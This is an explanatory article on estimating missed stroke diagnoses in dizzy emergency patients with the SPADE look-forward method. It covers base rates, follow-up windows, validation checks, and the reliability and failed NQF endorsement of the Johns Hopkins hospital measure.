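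Johns Hopkins Medicine argues that there is no need to adjust for age, illness or social circumstances, because each group of patients supplies its own base rate. A hospital with many elderly patients will have more coincidental strokes, but it will have them in both periods. Johns Hopkins also objects to adjusting for race, because doctors may misdiagnose some groups more often and an adjustment would hide this. However, a hospital that sees more dizzy patients with real strokes has more chances to miss one, and subtracting the base rate does not correct for this.

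### The later rate as a base rate

All of this assumes that, without any missed diagnoses, the patients would have had strokes in the first month at the same rate as they did months later. Their first-month rate could instead have been higher or lower than that.

The late rate may overstate the base rate because some late strokes also result from the missed diagnosis. A narrowed artery missed in March could still cause a stroke in September. Johns Hopkins Medicine assumes that late strokes are unrelated to the original diagnosis, so it calls its estimate conservative.

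Suppose that 30 of the 90 late strokes in the example resulted from missed diagnoses. The true base rate would then be 60/9, or 6.7 strokes per period, and the first-month excess would rise only from 40 to 43. Even if every late stroke resulted from a miss, the excess could not exceed 50, the number of early strokes. But with 30 late misses, the total harm over the year would be 73 strokes (30 late and 43 early), well above the measured 40. The measure is therefore a fairly robust estimate of early harm but may be a poor estimate of total harm.

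The doubled three-year risk of stroke or heart disease mentioned earlier comes from Lee, Ho and colleagues' *Increased Risk of Vascular Events in Emergency Room Patients Discharged Home* (2012), which compared 1,118 dizzy patients in Taiwan with other emergency patients. Before adjustment for other differences, the risk was 4.7 percent for the dizzy patients and 1.8 percent for the others. This is a good reason to take the base rate from the dizzy patients themselves, since a rate from other emergency patients would be too low. The study doesn't show whether the extra events came from generally worse arteries or from missed warnings that stayed untreated.

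The opposite failure is more damaging to the method. The risk of a coincidental stroke may be higher than usual in the weeks around an emergency visit, because something else is wrong with the patient at the time. A 49-year-old patient in the Texas study had a blood pressure of 209/93, went home with diagnoses that included dizziness and dangerously high blood pressure, and had a stroke two days later. The dizziness may have been the first sign of the stroke, or the high blood pressure may have caused the dizziness and then the stroke.

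Kerber and colleagues (2026) make this point about high blood pressure and diabetes in general. If such a condition causes both the dizzy spell and the stroke, there was no stroke for the doctor to find at the index visit. The subtraction would remove a steady risk of this kind, because it would appear in the late rate too, but a temporary one would remain in the excess. Treatment could also increase the excess, because a doctor who notices high blood pressure at the visit may prescribe something for it, which lowers the late rate.

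In the worked example, doubling the coincidental rate in the first month would reduce the excess from 40 strokes to 30. The coincidental rate that month would have to be five times the late rate to eliminate the excess.

Researchers can check for a temporary rise in general illness by counting heart attacks, a useful negative control because a missed stroke does not cause them. Johns Hopkins Medicine shows weekly rates after 56,746 discharges for benign dizziness in Kaiser Permanente's mid-Atlantic region. Strokes peaked in the first few weeks and heart attacks did not, so it is unlikely that the patients were simply unwell in general. But the comparison would not detect a problem that raises the risk of stroke alone, such as a bout of irregular heartbeat, which can make a person dizzy and also produce a clot that reaches the brain.

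Another check is to measure the base rate in other patients who visited an emergency department at about the same time. Atzema and colleagues used patients with kidney stones, and Chang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk of stroke in emergency department patients with acute dizziness*, used patients with abdominal or flank pain. From the Ontario comparison, Kerber and colleagues (2026) infer that at least 10 percent of the strokes after dizziness visits were unrelated to the visit. The late rate in Ontario gives almost the same share, since 1.8 is a tenth of 18. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is reassuring, at least for patients with an inner-ear diagnosis in Ontario.

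### Shorter and longer windows

Choosing the length of the early window involves the same trade-off as in a look-back study. If 36 of the 50 early strokes in the worked example had happened by day 14, a two-week window would have 4.7 expected strokes and an excess of about 31. The attributable rate would fall from 20 to about 16 per 10,000.

The counts from Kerber and colleagues (2026) allow the same calculation with real patients. There had been 26 strokes by day 2, 58 by day 7, 68 by day 14 and 94 by day 30. The study did not follow patients after day 30, so it has no late rate. The table below uses the late rates from California in 2005 (6.5 per 10,000) and from Ontario (1.8 per 10,000) instead.

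| Follow-up | Strokes | Expected at the California rate | Excess | Expected at the Ontario rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 26 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 25 |
| 7 days | 58 | 12 | 46 | 3 | 55 |
| 14 days | 68 | 23 | 45 | 6 | 62 |
| 30 days | 94 | 50 | 44 | 14 | 80 |

With the California rate, the excess stops growing after a week. Extending the window to 30 days adds only coincidental strokes, which then make up more than half of the total. With the Ontario rate, the excess keeps growing and ends up nearly twice as large. The choice of base rate matters more here than the choice of window, as long as the window is at least a week.

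The California rate seems closer to the true rate for these patients. Between day 15 and day 30 they had 26 strokes, equivalent to 6.3 per 10,000 in 30 days, and the daily rate was no lower than in the week before. Strokes from missed TIAs would normally be becoming less frequent by then. The location of the strokes also suggests that a large share were coincidental, because only 40 percent were in the back of the brain, where most strokes that cause dizziness occur. But 26 strokes is a small number, and only follow-up past day 90 could settle the question.

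In Ontario, a 30-day window seems slightly too short. About 27 patients had a stroke between day 31 and day 90, when the late rate would predict 15. That is an excess of about 12 strokes, compared with 68 in the first 30 days. A hospital could extend the window to 90 days to include them, but it would also include three times as many coincidental strokes, which would make its estimate less precise.

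### Diseases other than stroke

The look-forward design should work for any disease that is likely to get worse soon after a missed diagnosis. Liberman and Newman-Toker list headache followed by a burst aneurysm, chest pain followed by a heart attack, and fever followed by meningitis or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to an infection). When doctors can miss the same disease in patients with different symptoms, researchers can study those symptoms together.

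Sepsis shows why it helps to compare a group of patients with itself. Comparing patients whose sepsis doctors missed with patients whose sepsis they recognised can make a missed diagnosis look protective, because doctors probably recognise sepsis more easily in people who are already very ill. The review *Diagnostic Errors in Sepsis* includes a study by Bosetti and colleagues in which 2.3 percent of 3,794 patients with unrecognised sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.4 percent of 7,714 patients with recognised sepsis.

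A look-forward study could avoid that comparison by following patients who went home with a fever that a doctor had blamed on a virus, and counting sepsis admissions over the next days and the following months. The base rate would be harder to defend than it is for stroke, because Liberman and Newman-Toker require the later disease to be improbable if the first diagnosis was correct. An inner-ear disorder doesn't lead to a stroke, but a viral infection can lead to a bacterial one within days, and then to sepsis. The early rate would exceed the late rate even if every doctor had been right, so researchers would need a comparison group of patients with confirmed viral infections to estimate how much of the excess was due to missed diagnoses.

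## What a later stroke proves about the first visit

When a patient goes home with an inner-ear diagnosis and has a stroke nine days later, the doctor probably missed the first sign of it, but the stroke alone doesn't prove that. In the worked example, there were 50 strokes in the first month, 40 more than the base rate predicts. If missed diagnoses account for those 40, there is a four in five chance that any particular one of the 50 followed a missed diagnosis, and the billing records don't show which ones did.

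SPADE's conclusions are therefore about groups of patients. *The data of diagnostic error*, an editorial by Dhaliwal and Shojania that accompanied the SPADE paper, describes the method as inferring harm from a change in diagnosis that the researchers specified beforehand. Specifying the change beforehand is important because a database of millions of visits contains thousands of pairs of diagnoses, and in some pairs one diagnosis will follow the other surprisingly often by chance.

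Even a pair chosen in advance has several possible explanations. Some strokes are coincidences, and others may come from a new problem that began after the patient went home. For example, a woman with a real inner-ear infection might vomit for two days, fail to keep down her blood-thinning tablets and have a stroke. Dizzy patients might also be generally sicker than other people. In all these cases the first diagnosis was correct. Finally, the first diagnosis may have been wrong because the patient was already having a stroke, but one that no doctor taking reasonable care could have detected.

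### Checks on the inference

Liberman and Newman-Toker list twelve checks that researchers can run on a symptom-disease pair. They give the most weight to agreement between the two designs and to negative controls.

Coincidence is the easiest explanation to exclude, because it could not produce a peak in the first week. The two designs also agree. In the look-back design, dizziness visits are unusually common before strokes, and in the look-forward design, strokes are unusually common after dizziness visits. The look-back result came from nine states in 2009 and the first large look-forward result from California in 2005, so a fluke or a badly chosen comparison group in one study is unlikely to explain both. The agreement would be weak support if both results came from the same records, because a patient who went home dizzy and had a stroke nine days later would count in both. A shared cause,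 such as high blood pressure, could still explain both results.

Negative controls test whether the patients were simply ill. If they were, heart attacks should have peaked after dizziness visits, and visits for back and abdominal pain should have clustered before strokes, but neither happened. Newman-Toker and colleagues also used headache as a positive control, expecting an excess of headache visits before strokes, and they found one. The method could therefore evidently detect a link where there was one, which makes the lack of clustering for back and abdominal pain more convincing.

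Heart attacks can't reveal a cause that raises only the risk of stroke, but the location of the later strokes can help, because strokes that cause dizziness are mostly in the back of the brain. In 2021, Johns Hopkins asked the National Quality Forum (NQF), a US organisation that reviews measures of healthcare quality, to endorse its dizziness measure. The evidence it submitted, which appears in NQF's *Measure Worksheet 3614*, includes counts of strokes by location among Medicare patients who had gone home with a diagnosis of benign dizziness. The last two rows below are calculated from those counts.

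| Time after the index visit | Anterior (front) circulation | Posterior (back) circulation | Share in the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 67 | 76 | 53.1% |
| Days 91 to 360 | 359 | 106 | 22.8% |
| Average per 30 days in the late period | 40 | 12 | |
| Excess in the first 30 days | 27 | 64 | |

Strokes in the back of the brain were more than six times as frequent in the first month as later on, while strokes in the front were 1.7 times as frequent. General ill health would not raise the rate more in the back of the brain than in the front. But the numbers are small, because hospitals recorded a location for fewer than 1 percent of strokes. A doctor who knows that a patient was recently dizzy may also look harder at the back of the brain and be more likely to record a stroke there.

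The excess of strokes in the front of the brain is harder to interpret. Johns Hopkins points out that a clot from the heart can travel to either the front or the back, and that strokes in the front sometimes cause dizziness, so these too could be missed diagnoses. They could equally reflect a temporary rise in the risk of all strokes, for reasons unrelated to any error. If the second explanation is entirely right, the risk in the back of the brain would also have been 1.7 times its usual level, which would account for about 20 of the 76 strokes there and leave 56. Missed diagnoses would then still explain 39 percent of the 143 early strokes, down from 64 percent.

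Liberman and Newman-Toker also suggest comparing outcomes with known failures in the diagnostic process, such as relying on a CT scan to rule out a stroke. Dizzy patients in Ontario who had a CT scan before going home were about twice as likely to have a stroke within 30 days as those who did not. Clean scans may have falsely reassured doctors, but doctors also order scans for the patients who worry them most, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

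None of these checks can show whether a careful doctor would have caught the stroke. Strokes too subtle for any bedside test would be followed by the same early peak, in the same part of the brain, as strokes missed through carelessness. One member of the committee that reviewed the Johns Hopkins measure objected that even experienced doctors often need an MRI to be sure. Liberman and Newman-Toker accept that their method doesn't address this, because they follow the National Academies' definition of error. For anyone who counts only missed opportunities, the excess is an upper limit on the strokes that better diagnosis could have prevented in that month.

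### Whether better diagnosis reduces later strokes

To test whether the later strokes were preventable, researchers would have to improve diagnosis and see whether the early peak shrinks. Liberman and Newman-Toker call this "flattening the hump" and say it would probably be the most compelling validation of SPADE. In April 2021, Johns Hopkins told NQF that no clinical trial had yet shown a statistically significant fall in stroke admissions after dizziness visits. It was seeking funding for a trial with 10,000 patients. In a summary of a 2026 study by Kerber and colleagues, the journal editor wrote that it was still unclear how to reduce the number of poor outcomes.

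There is better evidence that diagnosis itself can improve. In the AVERT trial, a dizziness specialist received a short history of each patient and a recording of their eye movements, made with video goggles in the emergency department. When Johns Hopkins reported to NQF, a panel's final diagnosis was available for 83 of the 130 patients. Judged against those diagnoses, the specialist was substantially more accurate than the emergency doctors, especially for inner-ear disorders, though recognising these disorders more often does not necessarily prevent strokes.

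Johns Hopkins also runs a service called Tele-Dizzy, in which specialists assess emergency patients remotely with the same goggles. It reported that no patient had yet been admitted with a missed stroke within 30 days. This is encouraging, but strokes after dizziness visits are so rare that a short run without one is weak evidence. If the usual rate is 25 per 10,000, the probability of seeing no strokes by chance falls to 5 percent only after about 1,200 patients.

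In *Stroke hospitalization after misdiagnosis of "benign dizziness" is lower in specialty care*, Chang, Bery and Wang (2022) used SPADE methods and found fewer strokes among patients whom specialists had diagnosed with benign dizziness than among those diagnosed in general care. Specialists may well miss fewer strokes. But patients often wait to see a specialist, and those who get through the dangerous first days without a stroke are already at lower risk, whoever makes the diagnosis.

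The national trend is also hard to interpret. Across the hospitals in the Medicare data, the average attributable rate fell from 26.6 per 10,000 discharges in 2009–2011 to 17.7 in 2015–2017. Emergency doctors may have become better at recognising strokes, but the set of hospitals and the system of diagnosis codes also changed. Johns Hopkins doesn't connect the fall to any particular programme.

A large enough trial could settle the matter, but Kerber and colleagues calculate that it would need more than 200,000 index visits to detect a halving of the strokes that kill or disable. At the rates they observed, there would be about 43 such strokes among 100,000 patients without the intervention and 21 among 100,000 with it. Counting every stroke admission would make a smaller trial possible, but only where strokes are common. In a trial with 5,000 patients in each group, halving a rate of 12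 per 10,000 would mean 3 strokes instead of 6, which could easily be chance. Halving a rate of 80 per 10,000 would mean 20 strokes instead of 40, which the trial could probably detect.

### From strokes to missed diagnoses

The excess includes only the patients who were harmed. Fewer than 20 percent of people with an untreated TIA or minor stroke have a major stroke within 90 days, so the 40 excess strokes in the worked example imply at least 200 missed diagnoses. This estimate depends heavily on that percentage.

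| Share of missed patients who have a major stroke | Missed diagnoses implied by 40 excess strokes | Share of the 20,000 discharges |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 133 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 200 | 1.0% |
| 15% | 267 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 400 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 800 | 4.0% |

The last row looks too high. Only about 3 to 5 percent of dizzy emergency patients turn out to have a stroke, so if 4 percent of those sent home had one, doctors would be missing nearly all the strokes. But this assumes that researchers have found most of the strokes in dizzy patients. Seetge and Tarnutzer report that in the two small studies that gave everyone an MRI, 19.5 percent of patients whose only symptom was dizziness had a stroke. If that rate were typical, doctors would be missing far more strokes than the table shows, and very few of the missed strokes would lead to a major one.

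The right percentage is probably lower than 20, for two reasons. First, the 20 percent covers 90 days, while the worked example counts only strokes in the first 30. If a quarter of the strokes in the 90-day period happen after day 30, the figure for the first month is 15 percent. Second, some missed patients happen to be partly protected because they already take drugs that make clots less likely. About a quarter of the patients in the study by Kerber and colleagues were taking such drugs when they came in dizzy.

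On the other hand, some of the later admissions may not be new strokes. A patient who is still dizzy might return the next day and learn from an MRI that she had a minor stroke before her first visit. Her case is a missed diagnosis, but no major stroke followed it, so it shouldn't be multiplied by five. If half of the 40 excess admissions were like this, only 20 patients got worse. At a rate of 20 percent, that implies 100 missed diagnoses, which already include the 20 patients who returned without getting worse.

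Liberman and Newman-Toker think this is probably uncommon. They argue that a patient sent home with benign vertigo probably had no obvious signs of a stroke, so a later admission suggests that something got worse. Both possibilities are hard to test with billing records. Five missed diagnoses per excess stroke is a reasonable estimate, but anything from about two to ten seems defensible.

### How often the harm is serious

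Kerber and colleagues doubt that missed strokes are a large problem for patients who go home after a dizziness visit. In their Southern California study, they count 33 of the 94 strokes as causing death or disability, because the patient died or did not go home from hospital. That is about 1 in 2,500 patients.

They argue that the number caused by a missed diagnosis is lower still. Brain imaging showed a new stroke in the front of the brain in 55 percent of the patients and in the back in 40 percent (the abstract gives 59 percent for the front). Blocked arteries caused only 78 percent of the strokes, compared with the 90 percent or more they would expect if dizziness had been the first symptom. Of the 33 strokes that killed or disabled, 13 were in the back of the brain. If only those 13 were missed, the risk that a patient sent home would have a missed stroke that killed or disabled them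 was about 1 in 6,000. The risk is higher if some strokes in the front also began as missed TIAs, as the Medicare figures suggest, and lower if some of the 13 were coincidences.

Where patients go after hospital is an imperfect measure of how disabled they are. Of the 94 patients, 80 also had a score on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. When they left hospital, 42 of these 80 could walk without help, including 26 who had no symptoms. But more than a quarter of those who went home could not walk or look after themselves unaided. Counting everyone with a score of 4 or more gives 38 deaths and disabilities, or about 1 in 2,000, which is slightly worse than 1 in 2,500 but still rare. Some of these patients may have been disabled before the stroke.

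Kerber and colleagues also object to starting with stroke patients and counting how many were missed. *Hyperacute assessment of vertigo in suspected stroke* cites a systematic review which found that emergency doctors initially miss 17 percent of strokes, and 40 percent when dizziness is the only symptom. Such figures leave out the dizzy patients who never had a stroke, so Kerber and colleagues consider them a misleading guide to where to intervene.

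By one calculation, even a test that detected 98 percent of strokes and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of other patients would produce 25 false alarms for every true one. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent, it would produce 250.

SPADE's defenders could raise a serious objection to this calculation. The ratio of 25 to 1 counts only the strokes that later killed or disabled 1 patient in 2,500. A test at the index visit would detect every stroke present at the time, including those that never got worse. Depending on the base rate, between 44 and 80 of the 94 later strokes were beyond what coincidence would explain. If there were five missed diagnoses for each of these, doctors sent home between 220 and 400 patients who were having a stroke or TIA. The same test would then produce between two and four false alarms for each true one. A test that wrongly flagged 10 percent of patients would still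 produce 20 to 36, so the test would need to be very good. Kerber and colleagues suggest concentrating on patients with about a 10 percent chance of a stroke, such as those with new dizziness, no obvious medical cause and either abnormal eye movements or new trouble with balance. For them, a test that was right 90 percent of the time would give about one false alarm for each stroke found.

Defenders can also point out that a small risk to each patient adds up across a country. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* puts US emergency consultations for dizziness at about 4.4 million a year. If 3 to 5 percent of these patients have a stroke, that is 132,000 to 220,000 strokes. Johns Hopkins estimates that doctors miss 45,000 to 75,000 of them, or about a third.

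At the rates in Southern California, 4.4 million visits would lead to about 5,400 stroke admissions within 30 days, and about 1,900 of those would end in death or disability. These totals are on the high side because they assume every patient went home and include coincidental strokes. The national burden is serious but smaller than Johns Hopkins's estimate suggests. If 15 to 20 percent of 45,000 to 75,000 missed patients had a major stroke, there would be about 7,000 to 15,000 major strokes. Either doctors miss fewer strokes than Johns Hopkins estimates, or a smaller share of the missed patients have a major stroke.

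Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Southern California may also be unusually good at catching strokes. They gave 10 percent of these dizzy patients an MRI before sending them home, and had 12 strokes per 10,000 discharges, compared with the 20 to 80 that Johns Hopkins reports from other studies. At those higher rates, there would be 8,800 to 35,000 strokes nationally, again including coincidences. Even at the highest rate, a patient has a better than 99 percent chance of getting through the month without a stroke. A health system could reasonably tell such a patient not to worry and still spend money on finding strokes earlier. Kerber and colleagues think that money might do more good if spent on lowering blood pressure and other risks in all dizzy patients, which would help whether or not anyone had missed a stroke.

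### Patients examined a second time

A more direct way to find errors is to examine patients again, whether or not anything bad has happened to them. Comolli, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness*, did this with patients at a university hospital in Bern. Of 1,535 people who came to the emergency department with dizziness, 662 had a follow-up examination at the hospital's dizziness clinic within 90 days. The follow-up changed 31.4 percent of the diagnoses.

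Most of these changes supplied a missing diagnosis rather than correcting a wrong one. The emergency doctors had not settled on a cause in 249 cases, and the clinic found one in 145 of them. Among patients who had received a specific diagnosis at the first visit, the error rate was 18 percent.

Dangerous misses were less common. Comolli and colleagues found 29 patients, or 4.4 percent, with a stroke or TIA that the emergency doctors had not diagnosed. In 23 cases the doctors had not settled on a cause, and only 6 patients had been given a specific harmless explanation, such as an inner-ear disorder or the side effects of a drug. The clinic also found errors in the opposite direction, which SPADE's dizziness measure can't detect. Of 132 patients with an emergency diagnosis of stroke, 18 later had it changed, 4 of them to an inner-ear disorder.

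The 4.4 percent is not a fair estimate for dizzy patients in general. The treating doctors chose who should come back, presumably the patients they were least sure about. The hospital also receives difficult cases from elsewhere, and 10 percent of its dizzy patients had a stroke, two to three times the usual share. If none of the 873 patients without a follow-up had a missed stroke, the rate would be 1.9 percent. Adjusting for the hospital's high share of strokes lowers that to between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. In Southern California, five missed diagnoses for each excess stroke would come to between 0.3 and 0.5 percent of discharges. The two results are of the same order of magnitude, which gives some support to estimating errors from harms, although the adjustments are crude and some of the Bern patients were not sent home.

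Other researchers follow every patient but examine only some of them. Calgary EM's *Clinical Vertigo Risk Score* (2025) summarises a study in which researchers looked for strokes, TIAs, torn neck arteries and brain tumours within 30 days of a visit for dizziness. They searched hospital records and autopsy reports, and telephoned patients with a questionnaire about stroke symptoms. The calls can reveal strokes in people who never returned to the hospital, but not a missed TIA that caused no further symptoms, so this design still detects fewer errors than a second examination would.

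A second examination is also an imperfect standard. In Bern, the cause of dizziness remained unknown in 104 patients even after follow-up. Comolli and colleagues counted any change of diagnosis as an error, but the clinic's doctors saw patients later, when a disease may have become easier to recognise, and a patient can have a TIA between the two visits.

Liberman and Newman-Toker concede that nobody has validated SPADE directly against an independent gold standard. Johns Hopkins has checked that the billing codes are accurate by comparing them with patients' charts at four of its own hospitals, and it cites similar work on stroke codes elsewhere. Those comparisons show that the patients were diagnosed with benign dizziness and that most of the later strokes were real, but they don't show whether the first diagnosis was wrong. Chart review can't show that either, because the records are least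 complete where errors occur. Liberman and Newman-Toker propose comparing SPADE's classifications with video recordings of the visits or with data from trials such as AVERT.

A stronger test would be to give every patient sent home with a diagnosis of benign dizziness an MRI and a specialist examination within a few days. If 1 percent of them had a missed stroke, researchers would need to examine 20,000 patients to find 200. They would also have to treat the strokes they found, so they would not learn how many of those patients would have had a major stroke without treatment.

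## Scoring individual hospitals by later strokes

Across 20,000 discharges, chance mostly averages out. The excess of 40 strokes in the earlier example could plausibly have been 26 or 54, but not zero. A single emergency department sends home far fewer dizzy patients, so the same subtraction can give it a bad score in one period and a perfect one in the next, even if its care hasn't changed.

Suppose a department sends home 500 patients with a diagnosis of benign dizziness in three years, and their true risk of a stroke admission within 30 days is 25 per 10,000. The expected number of strokes is 1.25. Each stroke raises the crude rate by 20 per 10,000, nearly as much as the entire true rate. The table shows the expected results for many identical departments. The last column subtracts a base rate of 5 per 10,000, so the correct score for every department is 20.

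| Strokes within 30 days | Share of departments | Crude rate per 10,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 36% | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 22% | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 9% | 60 | 55 |
| 4 or more | 4% | 80 or more | 75 or more |

Real differences are also hard to detect. To avoid accusing ordinary departments, a regulator might act only on four or more strokes, which an ordinary department would reach 4 percent of the time. A department with twice the usual risk would reach four strokes only 24 percent of the time, so the regulator would miss about three out of four such departments.

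### Scores for 967 departments

Johns Hopkins proposed its dizziness measure, number 3614, for hospitals' own use and for public reporting and payment. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet* contains scores calculated from Medicare data for 2015 to 2017. Johns Hopkins identified 5,503 emergency departments but scored only the 967 with at least 250 dizziness discharges over those three years. These are mostly large departments, with 40,000 or more visits a year.

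The mean score was 17.70 per 10,000 and the standard deviation was 30.04. The lowest score was −29.15 and the highest 165.32.

The worksheet gives the number of patients as 383,017 in one place and 1,232,389 in another. The smaller number, about 396 per department, is almost certainly correct. All the departments in the Medicare data together had about 2.9 million index visits in ten years, or roughly 870,000 in three years, so 967 of them are unlikely to have had 1.2 million in that time.

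A negative score means that fewer patients had a stroke in the first month than expected from the base rate. For example, a department with 267 discharges, no early strokes and seven late ones would score about −29. The score is negative by chance, because a department cannot miss fewer than zero strokes.

About a third of the 967 departments scored zero or less, which is what chance would produce. Johns Hopkins puts the base rate at roughly 10 per 10,000, so the average early rate was about 28 per 10,000. At that rate, departments with 396 discharges would average 1.1 early strokes, and 33 percent of them would have none by chance.

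### Reliability

Reliability, in this setting, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between departments:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The signal is how much departments' true rates differ, and the noise is how much their scores would differ by chance if those rates were all the same. Reliability ranges from 0, where chance explains all the differences between scores, to 1, where it explains none. Doubling the number of discharges halves the noise variance, so larger departments get more reliable scores.

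| Dizziness discharges in three years | Median reliability |
|---|---|
| 250–499 | 0.582 |
| 500–749 | 0.710 |
| 750 or more | 0.807 |
| All 967 departments | 0.590 |

The usual threshold for reliability is 0.7. NQF's Scientific Methods Panel, which checks the statistics of proposed measures, still passed the measure on reliability, which five of its eight members rated moderate. Some members thought reliability would be adequate only above 500 discharges.

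Even a reliability of 0.590 looks too high. For a department of average size, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 27 per 10,000, and the observed standard deviation was 30. Reliability compares variances, the squares of these numbers, so chance accounts for about 730 of the total of 900. That leaves only about a fifth of the variance for real differences between departments. This calculation is rough, but it probably understates the noise because it treats every department as average in size.

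The explanation may be that a large number of departments had a perfect reliability of 1.0, which several panel members found odd. One asked whether these departments had no strokes. If Johns Hopkins estimated each department's noise from its own strokes, a department with none would appear to have no noise, although its score is as uncertain as any other. Panel members also complained that Johns Hopkins had not said which reliability statistic it used.

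The less reliable a department's score is, the closer the best estimate of its true rate is to the average, because more of the score's distance from the average is probably luck. If a department scores 60, the best estimate of its true rate is about 43 when the reliability is 0.59 and about 26 when it is 0.2.

### Few clear outliers

Johns Hopkins found statistically significant harm at only 8 of the 967 departments. (Some of the panel's comments say 8 of 927, but every other count uses 967.) It classed 627 departments as better than the national average and none as worse. The American Medical Association and the Federation of American Hospitals objected that patients and hospitals would learn little from a measure with so few outliers. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of departments would flag about ten, which is more than the 8 found here.

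Johns Hopkins blamed the data in its reply, published in the National Quality Forum's *Neurology, Spring 2021 Cycle* (2021). Medicare covers only about a fifth of emergency discharges, so a hospital that counted all its patients would have about five times as many index visits. Johns Hopkins estimated that a department with 15,000 visits a year could then reach 500 dizziness discharges in three years.

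More patients would help, though probably less than that suggests, because 88 percent of the Medicare patients in the test were 60 or older, and younger patients have fewer strokes. The Southern California rate, which covers adults of all ages, is 12 strokes per 10,000 discharges. At that rate, a department with 500 discharges would average 0.6 strokes and would have none more than half the time.

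Johns Hopkins also submitted a chart of ten years of Medicare data from 5,472 departments, with scores from below zero to 500 per 10,000. It attributed the most extreme scores to chance but argued that much of the rest reflected real differences in care. For departments with 20 to 200 dizziness discharges a year, it estimated that scores were off by no more than about 20 per 10,000 in either direction. That can't be right for the smallest of these departments, because 20 discharges a year is only 200 in ten years, so one stroke changes the rate by 50 per 10,000.

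The same data give much stronger evidence about groups of departments than about individual ones. Johns Hopkins compared departments that had at least 1,000 index visits in the ten years with those that had fewer. Each group had more than 1.4 million visits, and the smaller departments had more strokes, mainly in the first two weeks. So the smaller departments seem to miss more strokes, but their individual scores are the least reliable. Johns Hopkins suggested publishing scores only for larger departments and giving smaller ones their results privately, as Medicare does with some measures of deaths after a stroke. Patients would then have no public score for many of the departments where the risk is highest.

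### Audits of the diagnosis codes

The score depends on two sets of billing codes, one for benign dizziness and one for stroke. Johns Hopkins checked the dizziness codes against patients' charts at its own four hospitals. It assumed the code was correct if the patient had come in complaining of dizziness. For patients with other complaints, an emergency doctor and a specialist in balance disorders each read a random sample of charts and judged whether the first doctor had meant to record benign dizziness. A third reader settled any disagreements they could not resolve. The panel's summary lists the codes as 100 percent accurate.

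The auditors also read 67 charts whose main code was not for benign dizziness. In these charts, dizziness was the complaint or a secondary diagnosis, or the patient had a middle-ear diagnosis. One panel member quotes an accuracy of 95.52 percent (64 of 67) for this group.

Johns Hopkins relied on published studies for the accuracy of the stroke codes. In one from Seattle, 90 percent of the patients coded as having a stroke from a blocked artery really had one. A review of 77 studies, however, found that in most of them no more than 68 percent of the codes for acute stroke were correct. But false codes are probably about as common in the late period as in the early one, so the subtraction should remove many of them.

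These audits don't show that other hospitals use the codes in the same way, as a fair comparison requires. One member of NQF's Neurology Standing Committee, which decided whether to recommend the measure, said that doctors often record such patients as having nausea. If one hospital does this and its neighbour records dizziness, their scores are based on different groups of patients, even though neither has made a coding mistake.

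The choice of stroke codes also affects how departments rank. When Johns Hopkins recalculated the scores with a narrower list that covered only strokes from blocked arteries, about 77.5 percent of pairs of departments kept the same order, and the rest swapped places.

### Differences between patients

The American Medical Association asked why the measure made no adjustment for patients' illnesses or social circumstances. Johns Hopkins replied that the base rate already allows for these, and that an adjustment could hide differences in how well doctors diagnose different groups. One panel member suggested reporting scores separately for each group so that these differences would stay visible. That would work for the country as a whole, but dividing one department's 1.25 expected strokes among several groups would leave almost nothing to compare.

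Both associations also asked whether a hospital should be held responsible for patients who leave against medical advice. In the nine-state study, these patients had almost three times the odds of a missed stroke. Johns Hopkins said it had excluded them and apologised for not making this clear. It had stated in its written specification that the measure had no exclusions.

### What a hospital could do about its score

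The measure failed instead for lack of evidence that hospitals can do something to improve the outcome, which NQF asks for before it endorses an outcome measure. Johns Hopkins pointed to HINTS, a set of three bedside tests of eye movement and alignment that can distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear disorder. Committee members replied that nobody had shown that using HINTS reduces later strokes, and that few emergency departments have a neurologist available to do it. One member cited a study of about 2,000 patients in which HINTS had identified no stroke or other cause in the brain.

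Johns Hopkins answered that if doctors recognise more strokes and treat them early, fewer patients should return with a major stroke, and the score should fall. It cited evidence that emergency clinicians trained in these tests had correctly identified 92.9 percent of the patients with a dangerous cause and 96.4 percent of those without one. In trials with more than 10,000 patients, starting two anti-clotting drugs together within a day of a TIA or minor stroke reduced major strokes over the next three weeks by 34 percent.

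It also reported that specialists at Tele-Dizzy, its remote specialist service, diagnosed strokes in 20 of 287 patients (7.0 percent), compared with 1 of 374 similar patients seen when the service was closed. Part of this large difference may reflect which patients the emergency doctors referred.

The committee thought the link between better diagnosis and better outcomes was too indirect, and in June 2021 it voted 9 to 4 against the evidence for the measure. Johns Hopkins asked it to reconsider, partly because NQF had not allowed the lead developer, who sat on the committee, to present the measure. The second vote, in October, was 10 to 5 against, according to the National Quality Forum's *Neurology Standing Committee* (2021). Johns Hopkins then withdrew the measure to prepare a stronger submission.

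In the same cycle, the committee found insufficient evidence for a measure of how radiologists report narrowed arteries in the neck, but made an exception because it thought the benefits outweighed the harms. Several members were worried about the harms of the dizziness measure.

Johns Hopkins later resubmitted the measure as number 3746, under the name Avoid Hospitalization After Release with a Misdiagnosis—ED Stroke/Dizziness. In *Support outcome measures that reduce misdiagnosis of dizziness and stroke*, the Vestibular Disorders Association, a patients' group, asked its supporters to back a patient safety committee's recommendation to endorse the measure. Battelle, a research organisation, was collecting the public comments. The committee's recommendation is not a final endorsement and does not show that any federal programme uses the measure. In 2021, no public reporting or payment programme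 used the original version, though Johns Hopkins and Kaiser Permanente's mid-Atlantic region used it internally.

### Improving the score without improving the diagnosis

The measure includes only patients who go home with benign dizziness as their main diagnosis, so a department could improve its score by recording a different diagnosis for the patients who worry its doctors most. Suppose three of its 500 patients have an early stroke, a crude rate of 60 per 10,000. If the doctors had recorded nausea for 50 of the riskiest patients, including two of those three, the rate would be 1 in 450, or 22 per 10,000, even though the same patients went home and had strokes.

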